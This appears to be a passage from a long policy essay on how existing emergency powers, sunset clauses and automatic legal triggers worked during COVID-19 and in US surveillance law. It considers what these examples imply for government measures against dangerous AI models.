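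## Acting under powers that already exist, as in COVID-19

The FAA could ground the Boeing 737 MAX within days because Congress had given it that power long before. In a crisis, governments often use authority that an earlier legislature granted instead of passing a new law. A government that defers an AI safety measure might therefore manage without it if an existing power covers the threat. The COVID-19 pandemic is a good test of such powers because nearly every government faced the same emergency at the same time and had to find a legal basis for its response.

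### American emergency powers in early 2020

On 31 January 2020, Alex Azar, the secretary of health and human services, declared a public health emergency under the Public Health Service Act. Such a declaration lasts 90 days unless the secretary renews it, and it does fairly little unless the president also declares an emergency. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and the two declarations together let Azar waive many rules of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. Hospitals could then treat patients outside their usual buildings and still be paid. Neither declaration needed a vote in Congress, but the second came six weeks after the first.

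The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. President Trump invoked it for medical supplies on 18 March 2020, but said he would use it only in a worst case. Nine days later he told Health Secretary Alex Azar to use it on General Motors, which then agreed to make 30,000 ventilators for $489 million. The legal power already existed, so the delay was due to the president's reluctance to use it.

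State governors issued most American stay-at-home orders. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, describes an unprecedented increase in governors making law alone under their states' emergency statutes. He argues that some of the public resistance to COVID-19 rules may have come about because these statutes give governors almost all the power to make emergency rules.

### Emergency use authorization

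The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug or vaccine only after a long review. Emergency use authorization is a faster route that Congress created in the Project BioShield Act of 2004, after someone had posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. It works in three steps:

1. The health secretary determines that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent.
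2. The secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency use of a type of product, such as tests or drugs.
3. The FDA authorizes a particular product if it finds that the disease is serious, that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

Congress thus set the procedure and the standard of proof 16 years before anyone knew of the virus, and left the choice of products to the FDA. The power is designed for one kind of action, the early release of a medical product, but it covers many possible threats.

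Azar completed the first two steps for tests on 4 February 2020, and the FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day. But many of the CDC's kits had a faulty component. Hospital laboratories could have used their own tests if the emergency declaration had not led the FDA to expect each laboratory to get an authorization first. In normal times, the FDA rarely enforced its rules on tests that a laboratory made for its own patients. It relaxed the stricter policy on 29 February, after the country had lost more than three weeks.

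The FDA also authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had been promoting, for some hospital patients on 28 March. It withdrew the authorization on 15 June, after trials had found no benefit. The FDA told vaccine manufacturers that it wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose. It authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December, after a trial with about 44,000 participants, and fully approved it eight months later. The FDA had used the same legal power for the December authorization as for its mistake in March, and it succeeded the second time partly because it had much better evidence.

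An AI regulator could not simply copy this tool. Emergency authorization relaxes an existing ban on selling unapproved vaccines. Federal law does not require developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, so a comparable power over AI would have to impose a restriction.

### A draft influenza bill and the English lockdown

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. An official analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists 22 lessons from the exercise and what officials did about each. One result was a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which according to the analysis "formed the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020". But when officials wrote the analysis, after COVID-19 had arrived, the government had fully dealt with only eight of the lessons. It had paused work on an overall plan for running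 the response so that staff could prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

The draft helped ministers move quickly. They introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020 and it became law on 25 March, after four sitting days by the UK Parliament's count. At more than 300 pages, it was too long to scrutinise closely in that time. Its contents reflect its origins in the influenza draft, which had set out "legislative easements" to relax rules that would otherwise slow down overstretched services. The new Act likewise made it easier to bring back retired doctors and nurses, hold court hearings by video and register deaths.

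But the rule that most changed people's lives was made under an older law. Boris Johnson told people in England to stay at home on 23 March, and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, made this legally binding three days later with regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. In a House of Lords debate, recorded in *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers* (2022), a minister confirmed that the 1984 Act was the main legislation behind the pandemic response. Parliament had added the relevant powers to the Act in 2008, after the SARS outbreak. Scotland and Northern Ireland had no equivalent powers and obtained them through the Coronavirus Act, so the postponed bill was essential to their lockdowns but not to England's.

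The older Act gave Parliament less control. By the end of the 2019–21 session ministers had made 425 sets of COVID-19 regulations, 398 of them under procedures that let a minister sign a rule into law before Parliament considers it. The House of Commons did not debate the first lockdown regulations until 4 May, nearly six weeks after they took effect. Critics argued that Parliament had meant the 1984 Act for restricting particular people and places, not for confining a whole population. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in December 2020, long after the first lockdown had ended.

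The new Act did not always produce better results than the old one. It let police detain people who might be infectious. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under that power and found that all of them were wrong, often because there was no evidence that the person might be infectious.

### Border expulsions under Title 42

On 20 March 2020 the CDC used a 1944 law to stop migrants without valid documents from entering the United States across its land borders. The law, in Title 42 of the US Code, allows the government to suspend the "introduction of persons" from a country when necessary to keep out a disease. It does not mention expelling people who have already arrived. Immigration law allows anyone who reaches American soil to ask for asylum, but under the CDC's order border agents could send most migrants back within hours without hearing their claims.

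The order had a health rationale, because migrants would otherwise have waited together in crowded holding cells while the virus spread. But Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's second most senior official, later told House investigators that most of the evidence at the time did not support the order. American citizens, permanent residents and lorry drivers, who could carry the virus just as easily, kept crossing the border. According to the New York Times, Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser on immigration, had looked into using public health powers at the border in 2019, during a mumps outbreak in detention centres.

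President Biden kept the order long after vaccines were widely available. By the time it ended in May 2023, agents had carried out about 2.8 million expulsions, many of them of people who tried to cross more than once. When a group of states went to the Supreme Court in 2022 to keep the policy in place, their main concern was the cost of migration. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". Both administrations had found a disease power with few conditions convenient for controlling immigration.

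### Evidence from other countries

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different*, used daily data on 158 countries to study why. They scored each constitution on how hard it is to declare an emergency and on how much power the government gains by doing so, for example to dissolve parliament or censor the media. Governments that stood to gain more power were much more likely to declare an emergency, while the difficulty of declaring one made no clear difference. Many governments also used decrees as a substitute. Among democracies whose constitutions allow few decrees, 79 percent declared an emergency. Among those with strong decree powers, 41 percent did so if an emergency brought few extra powers and 60 percent if it brought many.

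Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose. They conclude that governments behaved as "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but this result does not support the second claim. They also say that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media, and they counted 132 hostile acts against journalists, such as arrests and bans on reporting. Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to commit such acts than those that had not, so it seems that a government determined to arrest journalists could do so without declaring one.

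The same economists have also studied whether emergencies were legal. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about one in seven, to be unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies. For the pandemic, by contrast, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) find in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and in countries with a stronger rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions. This may partly be because a government bound by more rules has more opportunities to break them, but it is still a reason not to assume that a well-run democracy will use emergency powers lawfully.

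Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) are more optimistic. In *The Bound Executive*, they found that courts in many countries reviewed emergency measures, that legislatures supervised governments fairly actively, and that regional governments sometimes resisted. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that dozens of lawsuits against a government also show how often it tried to exceed its powers. Both can be right, since a court can strike down an unlawful measure after it has already been in force for months.

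A government can act quickly without declaring a constitutional emergency. Houlihan and Underwood (2021), in *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic*, cite a survey of 106 countries in which a slight majority of governments relied on ordinary legislation, usually on public health, although most could have declared an emergency under their constitutions. They also note that a legislature that passes a law during a crisis takes part in the decision and can fit the law to the event, but may draft it badly or leave out a time limit. If the legislature acts beforehand, it has more time to deliberate, but the executive usually decides alone when to use the power. Preparation may also reduce the need for drastic measures. *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave* (University of Gothenburg) reports that countries better prepared for a pandemic were less likely to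 declare an emergency.

### Which American powers could reach a dangerous AI system

Governments could act quickly against COVID-19 because legislatures had foreseen epidemics and already granted the powers to respond. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a thorough system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, though older laws might authorize parts of it. The laws usually suggested are the Defense Production Act and those governing export controls and emergency economic powers.

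Export controls are probably the fastest of these. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company for particular products by sending it an "is informed" letter. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a control can apply to a developer's own foreign staff. But export controls don't govern Americans' use of a technology at home. The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off everyone only because the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as quoted in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept both models running for Americans, however dangerous the models were.

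The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions that involve foreign interests. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, so the law is poorly suited to an American model that misbehaves in an American data centre. It also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* still includes the law among powers that a president might be able to use on AI. Lawfare addresses the narrower question of whether a president could force companies to submit models for vetting. It quickly dismisses both this law and the Communications Act of 1934, and treats only the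 Defense Production Act as a serious possibility.

The Defense Production Act applies to "national defense", but the Mercatus Center shows that the statute defines this term to include homeland security and emergency preparedness. The Act lets the government demand information from companies, and President Biden used this power as the basis for the safety reporting rules in his 2023 executive order on AI. But Congress wrote the Act to get companies to produce things, and it contains no clear power to make them stop. A president might try to use the Act's power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to take computing away from a dangerous training run, but the company would almost certainly sue.

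The table shows how far each law would probably reach in three situations.

| Law | Unreleased model on its developer's computers | Model that the public uses online | Weights that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Access by foreign staff | Access by foreign users | Generally nothing, because published technology is exempt |
| Emergency economic powers | Little, unless the threat is foreign | Dealings with foreign users or owners, subject to the exemption for information | Very little |
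| Defense Production Act | Information about the model and its tests | The same information | Information from the original developer |

The Hugging Face breach belongs in the first column. None of the three laws clearly allows an official to order such a model switched off.

The courts may also stop a president from stretching an old law to cover a new problem. During the pandemic, the CDC used disease-control powers from a 1944 law to ban evictions, and the Department of Labor used a workplace safety law to require vaccination or testing at large companies. The Supreme Court ended the eviction ban in August 2021, almost a year after the CDC first imposed one, and blocked the vaccination rule in January 2022. The essay *Emergency Powers During a Viral Pandemic* argues that powers which might justify emergency action in foreign policy give a president much less authority at home. Export controls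 and emergency economic powers are mainly foreign-policy tools, but an order to shut down an American company's service to American users would be largely domestic.

### The cost of keeping a power ready

A standing power can also work against safety, depending on who holds it. In February 2026, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted military use of its models. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) explains that this could have meant forcing Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without built-in safety limits. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that nobody had ever used the law to make a company supply a product it considered unsafe. Less than three years earlier, a different president had used the Act to obtain safety test results.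 A power can also influence companies when nobody formally uses it. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that a senior defence official promised to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government.

The earlier model can show how much misuse would be worth tolerating. Take the same example (a 20 percent chance of a real threat, a cost of 10 and a benefit of 100). If Congress would pass a postponed bill half the time, and the bill would secure 70 percent of the benefit, waiting is worth 6. If a standing power would secure the same share, but the executive would use it nine times out of ten, it is worth 10.8 before subtracting any harm from misuse. Congress should therefore prefer the standing power only if it expects that harm to be less than 4.8. Misuse can do harm even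 if the threat never appears, and the harm grows with the number of purposes the power could serve.

The wording of a power affects how easily officials can misuse it. To authorize a vaccine, the FDA has to make specific findings about that vaccine, which outside scientists can check against trial data. Under the 1944 law behind Title 42, officials need only judge that a disease abroad poses a serious danger, which was true for most of the pandemic whatever the government's motive. Having to make specific findings did not stop the FDA from mistakenly authorizing hydroxychloroquine, but it gave the agency clear grounds to reverse that decision within three months.

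Time limits help too. Britain already had a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The government chose not to use it for COVID-19, though a parliamentary committee thought it could have served as a "stop-gap" while members examined the Coronavirus Bill properly. A similar law for AI could limit any emergency halt to 30 days, but Congress would have to pass it before the emergency.

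## Whether crisis measures last, lapse or are reversed

A time limit on an emergency power matters only if legislators let it run out, and there are two opposite predictions about whether they will. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows like a ratchet. It takes on new powers in a war or a depression and gives some up afterwards, but never shrinks back to the size it would have been without the crisis. Officials and businesses that benefit from a programme defend it, and the public gets used to it. A power can also survive until someone finds a new purpose for it. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war with Germany, and in 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close every US bank for several days.

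According to the backlash view, crisis measures use up public trust. Once the danger has passed, legislators take powers away from officials, including some that predate the crisis, so the government has less authority in the next emergency.

Both predictions affect the value of waiting. If Higgs is right, a needless law passed after a false alarm does lasting harm because it stays in force. If the backlash view is right, an unpopular emergency order lowers p, the chance of later action, for every measure the government is still postponing. A temporary power that ends on schedule and leaves the government's powers as they were before is evidence against both.

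### Section 215, from 2001 to 2020

Congress originally set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005, including Section 215, which widened investigators' access to business records.

| Date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 2005 and February 2006 | Extended all 16 provisions twice, by about five weeks each time |
| March 2006 | Made 14 permanent and extended Section 215 and roving wiretaps to the end of 2009 |
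| December 2009 to May 2011 | Extended those two provisions four times, finally to 1 June 2015 |
| June 2015 | Let them lapse on 1 June, then renewed them the next day with new limits, in the USA FREEDOM Act |
| November 2019 | Extended them by three months, to 15 March 2020 |
| March 2020 | Let them lapse |

The most controversial use of Section 215 was secret for most of this time. After the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. The foreign intelligence surveillance court first approved the programme under Section 215 in May 2006, two months after Congress had renewed the section, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The public did not know about the programme during the renewals of 2009 to 2011. Members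 of Congress could read a classified summary, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to other members. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme through the *Guardian* in June 2013.

The board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, then examined the classified record. Its chairman, David Medine, presented its report to the House Judiciary Committee (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). The board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and it recommended ending the programme. Two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote dissents (Free Government Information). Brand objected that a programme can be worth keeping even if it has not yet stopped an attack. She had a point, since several years without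 a success is limited evidence against a tool meant for rare events, but her argument would justify keeping almost any such tool indefinitely.

The USA FREEDOM Act ended bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies, which had to hand over records linked to a particular suspect if a court ordered it. This did little better than bulk collection. The board later found that the replacement program cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI new information. The NSA stopped using the program in early 2019.

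This history supports the ratchet only in part. Fourteen of the 16 provisions became permanent, and bulk collection went on for about 14 years. But it did end, and after March 2020 the law on business records went back to its pre-PATRIOT Act wording, except for investigations that had already begun. The expiry date helped reformers in 2015, because members who wanted to keep Section 215 would lose it if they blocked the reform bill. It had not helped before 2013, when few people knew what there was to reform. The final lapse was partly accidental. Both chambers voted in 2020 to renew the section, in different versions, but gave up after President Trump threatened a veto.

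### State health powers after COVID-19

Kaiser Health News found in September 2021 that legislatures in at least 26 US states had restricted the powers that governors and health officials had used during COVID-19 (Becker's Hospital Review, *At least 26 states have limited public health powers during pandemic*). At least 16 states had limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. In some of these states, legislators gave that authority to themselves or to local politicians (Medical Xpress, 2021).

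The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023), at Temple University, counted 1,531 bills on emergency health powers introduced by state legislators between January 2021 and 20 May 2022, of which 191 became law. Of these, 65 laws in 25 states limited emergency authority, while 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health. *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022) counted only limits on the orders of governors and state health officials, and found them in force in 21 states on 20 May 2022.

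The restrictions took several forms:

- Utah shortened emergency orders, narrowed what they could cover and let the legislature end them.
- Kansas let a county replace the governor's order with a weaker one.
- North Dakota required elected officials to approve some health officers' actions.
- Tennessee barred the governor and health officials from requiring COVID-19 vaccination.

State legislatures passed fewer laws limiting public health authority after 2022 but did not stop. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (Huang Briggs, Platt and Zellers, 2024) counts 12 more between May 2022 and October 2023, along with four laws strengthening that authority. It argues that the trend has reversed, but its evidence concerns vaccines. Of 196 bills in early 2023 on school vaccination and on who may give vaccines, 11 passed, and eight of those let more health workers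 give them. ASTHO, the association of state health officials, reports that at least four states changed public health authority in 2024. Idaho went further in 2025 with its Medical Freedom Act. Healthbeat's *Idaho's Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025) warns that the act's ban on isolating or excluding contagious people may conflict with federal safety rules.

Some of these laws did more than undo the 2020 expansion of powers. KCUR's *Weakened public health powers in Kansas raise outbreak risks* (2026) reports that Kansas and Utah weakened quarantine and isolation powers, which health officials had used long before COVID-19. These changes fit the backlash view. New York, also among the 21 states, fits it less well because in March 2021 its legislature mainly withdrew extra powers it had given the governor a year earlier.

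It is less certain that lost trust caused these laws. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law, told KCUR that the backlash was enormous, particularly in Republican states. Huang Briggs and colleagues blame well-organised national campaigns backed by a vocal minority, though they belong to a partnership that helps health departments resist such laws. If they are right, fewer people had turned against public health than the number of laws suggests. Some of the limits may also be improvements. James Hodge of Arizona State University told KCUR that he was fine with more accountability for the most restrictive measures. Moran-McCabe and Baumle found no studies of how the new laws had affected people's health.

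Limiting one emergency power may change little if officials have others. In October 2020 Michigan's supreme court ruled that Governor Gretchen Whitmer could not extend her state of emergency without the legislature's approval. Days later, her health department issued new mask rules under a different law. The Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026) counts 30 Michigan laws that grant emergency powers. In 2022 the legislature passed eight bills to limit such laws, but Whitmer vetoed them. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, helped bring the lawsuit that led to the 2020 ruling and favours time limits on emergency powers.

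Preparedness funding also shrank, but the backlash explains only part of the decline. The main federal grant that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies was about $940 million in 2002, after the September 11 and anthrax attacks. It had fallen to $675 million by 2020, before the backlash against lockdowns, so fading attention is the likelier cause. The grant rose slightly during the pandemic. In March 2025 the Trump administration moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era health grants, saying the pandemic was over, though a federal court blocked the cuts in states that sued. Some state funding was also short-lived. Indiana raised its public health spending to $150 million a year after a commission studied the failures of the pandemic, then cut it to $40 million in 2025. But Oregon, which had begun to modernise its health system before COVID-19, increased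 its funding from about $61 million for 2021–2023 to $110 million for the next two years.

### Britain's two-year act

Britain's Coronavirus Act came closer to ending as planned. Parliament set most of it to expire after two years and required the House of Commons to vote every six months on keeping its temporary provisions. Members could only accept or reject these as a whole, and they accepted them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Ministers gave up some powers early, including the police power to detain people. Most of the remaining temporary provisions expired in March 2022.

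However, the 1984 law behind England's lockdown had no expiry date, and ministers still have its powers. Scotland, which had relied on the temporary act, permanently gave its own ministers similar powers in 2022. Parliament also made some lasting changes in a hurry. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* examines a 2020 insolvency law that ministers expected to be useful beyond the pandemic, and concludes that the law departed from the government's earlier plan in "material and undesirable ways".

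### Why legislators usually renew, and when they fail to

A sunset clause means that a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to pass new legislation to get their way. Repealing an ordinary federal law takes a majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters need the same to extend it.

Congress still extended Section 215 nine times. Renewal is often routine because the agency that uses a power knows most about it and can warn of disaster if the power lapses. Legislators risk little by renewing a useless power, but they could be blamed for the next attack if they vote against renewal. Leaders can also attach a renewal to a must-pass bill, as they did with Section 215 in 2009 and 2019, so members never vote on it separately.

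Routine renewal broke down in 2026 for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Congress enacted it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Critics see it as an example of the ratchet. Privacy advocates quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) say that a temporary counterterrorism power has spread to drug and cybersecurity cases. In April 2026 a five-year renewal failed and Congress passed a ten-day extension, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the section lapsed the next day. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702*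 reports that it had still not been renewed in late November.

Some members of Congress had objected to Section 702 itself and wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, but the immediate dispute was over an appointment. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) explains that Democrats refused to support an extension because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, who had no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director. Trump later said he would oppose renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. An expiry date thus lets every faction demand unrelated concessions in return for its votes.

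The lapse had little immediate effect, because a court order from March 2026 allowed collection to continue for a year. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) adds that the government's older powers to wiretap individual suspects do not expire. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that collection had not declined substantially.

Legislators may also have to decide without the facts, as they did before 2013. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the opinion behind the March order was still secret in late October, six weeks after the legal deadline for releasing it or a summary. The opinion reportedly criticised how the FBI searched for Americans' messages. Renewal did not depend much on usefulness either. The oversight board found almost no value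 in the bulk telephone programme and, six months later in 2014, judged Section 702 valuable. Yet Section 702 lapsed, while Congress had repeatedly renewed the authority for the telephone programme.

### Romano's proposal for expiry with review

Romano and Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, argue for sunset clauses in financial laws passed after a crisis. Romano is the law professor who studied the rules passed after Enron, and Levin is an ecologist at Princeton. They note that legislators act when they know least about what caused the crisis, that the resulting laws are hard to change, and that financial firms keep inventing new products. They compare sunsetting to how populations evolve through mutation and recombination, and want legislators to use each review to improve the rules as well as decide whether to keep them.

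Romano's version involves more than an expiry date. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* describes the steps:

1. Congress writes into the law the criteria by which to judge it.
2. The law expires after five or six years.
3. Congress and the president appoint independent experts, who assess the law against those criteria.
4. The experts recommend repeal, replacement or renewal, and Congress has to vote on their recommendation.

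The mandatory vote is the weak point, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from changing its own rules and declining to hold the vote.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objects that the industry would capture the process and that agencies correct bad rules over time anyway. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* gives Romano's reply that financial firms often disagree with one another, that pension funds and unions lobby too, and that a public review would expose a captured agency. Coffee's concern about lobbying is still reasonable, because the public is less attentive after five years while the industry's interest stays the same.

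But permanent laws face the same pressure. In 2010, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, then raised the general threshold to $250 billion in 2018 after banks lobbied for the change. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks that lobbied, had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve put much of the blame on the bank's managers but also found that looser rules had impeded supervision. A sunset clause would have made the banks' task even easier, since they would only have had to block a renewal.

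Romano concedes that an expiry date creates uncertainty for firms, but thinks five or six years is long enough for financial companies to plan around. That may be true of the first period, but not once Congress starts extending a law by days or weeks. Before Section 702 lapsed, some telecommunications companies warned that they might stop collecting data for fear of legal liability.

Useful rules can also expire because Congress is busy with something else. A 2015 law that protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, as the federal government shut down over a budget dispute. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end of January 2026.

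A calculation with invented renewal rates illustrates how much the review matters. Suppose a threat lasts 20 years, and Congress renews a law against it nine times out of ten but never revives it after a lapse. On average, the law would be in force 86 percent of the time if it expired every five years, and 44 percent if it expired every year. A harmful law with the same renewal rate would last just as long, so an expiry date alone does not separate good laws from bad ones. If an expert review raised the renewal rate to 95 percent for good laws and lowered it to 50 percent for bad ones, a five-year sunset would keep good laws in force 93 percent of the time and bad ones 47 percent. Nobody has tested Romano's full procedure on a major financial law.

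Another reason legislators avoid sunset clauses, Romano suspects, is that they dislike leaving a decision to a future Congress and may take an expiry date as an insult to their work.

### Keeping an AI measure in force while AI changes

The burdens of surveillance were mostly hidden, while everyone felt those of a lockdown, which may explain why bulk collection lasted for years and lockdowns provoked a backlash. A duty on AI developers to report incidents would instead burden a few rich companies, which would notice at once. It would probably face the kind of steady lobbying that weakened the bank rules. An order that cut millions of people off from an AI service would be more like a lockdown, and if officials gave it without good reason, legislators might take away their power to issue such orders.

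Romano's interval of five or six years may be too long for AI. Less than four years passed between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the breach of Hugging Face. But a short interval for the whole law seems risky, given the 44 percent figure. Congress could make the basic duty permanent and set deadlines only for updating details that become outdated, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's computing threshold. The old threshold would have to stay in force until the department replaced it, because otherwise the duty would apply to nobody if the department missed the deadline.

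Whether a measure should lapse or continue by default depends on whether it would be worse to lose it or to keep it too long. If a duty to report incidents lapsed, officials could miss the next danger, so the duty could continue after a review unless Congress votes to repeal it. Misuse is a greater concern with an emergency power to halt a model, so strict expiry is easier to defend. In either case, reviewers would need to see how officials had used the power and what companies had reported before the vote took place. A permanent statute would be harder to undo than an executive order such as President Biden's on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025.

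## Laws that take effect when a condition is met

With an automatic trigger, the legislature enacts a rule in advance, and the rule takes effect once somebody finds that a stated condition has been met. This is the reverse of a sunset clause. Lawmakers can debate the rule while nobody is frightened, and they don't have to pass anything during the crisis. A trigger also obliges an official to act, whereas most of the powers that governments used against COVID-19 only allowed it.

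In 1985 Congress used a trigger to try to eliminate the federal deficit within six years. The law is usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, after its sponsors. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) describes how it worked, and its five parts are the ones that any trigger needs:

1. The indicator was the forecast deficit for the coming year. The White House's budget office and Congress's budget office each made an estimate.
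2. The threshold was a maximum deficit that fell every year, plus a margin for error.
3. The certifier was the comptroller general, who heads the GAO. He reviewed the two estimates and reported his own conclusions to the president.
4. The action was a "sequestration" order. The president had to cut spending across the board, with half of the cuts coming from defence, though the law exempted some programmes.
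5. The override was a period in which Congress could pass its own savings and so avoid some or all of the cuts.

### What the US Constitution allows

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that imposed duties once the president found that a condition had been met, even though Congress may not give the president its lawmaking power. The law, an 1890 tariff act, let in sugar, coffee, tea and a few other goods duty-free. If a country that exported them taxed American products in a way that the president found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and its goods would face duties that Congress had already fixed. The court held that Congress had made the law and that the president was only its agent in determining whether the condition had been met.

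Justice Lucius Lamar disagreed, and his objection is still useful to anyone drafting a trigger. He accepted trade laws of 1809 and 1810 that depended on whether Britain or France had changed certain decrees, because Congress had defined the event. But he thought the 1890 law gave the president power to make policy, because it depended on what the president "may deem" unreasonable and let him decide how long the suspension should last.

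In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a looser arrangement. The president could raise or lower a tariff by up to half to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs, after a commission had investigated and held a hearing. President Coolidge had used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The court said that Congress may let an official decide when a law takes effect if the right time depends on future conditions, and may delegate such decisions if it provides an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to pass. The court has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025).

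Choosing who certifies that the condition has been met is harder. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the court struck down the comptroller general's role in the deficit law because Congress could remove him from office, and Congress may not keep control over someone who performs an executive task such as ordering budget cuts. In testimony to a House committee, *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar*, GAO accepted that it could no longer do the job. The drafters had expected a challenge and written a fallback, under which a joint committee would put the two budget offices' figures to a quick vote in both chambers. Congress used it within weeks to save the cuts already made for 1986. But because the fallback needed a vote, the cuts were no longer automatic, and in 1987 Congress gave the certifier's job to the White House's budget office alone.

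Since June 2026 Congress has had even less room to create an independent certifier. Its usual method was a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for good cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), presidents can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The law is void if Congress can dismiss the person who certifies an AI danger, and a president who has that power and dislikes AI regulation can replace the certifier.

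Congress could still get technical findings from outside the government. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025) explains that the court also rejected a complaint that the telecommunications regulator had given away its power to a private company, which calculated figures while the regulator made the final decisions. An AI law could use a testing organisation in the same way and require the agency to publish its reasons if it rejects the organisation's findings.

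The Constitution also limits the override. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to cancel an official's decision only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. If the president wanted to keep a triggered AI restriction, its opponents would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to stop it.

### Triggers that watched the wrong number

| Trigger | Indicator and threshold | Certifier | Action |
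|---|---|---|---|
| Extended unemployment benefits (1970) | At least 5 percent of a state's insured workers are claiming benefits, and the rate is at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years | State agencies and the US Department of Labor | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits |
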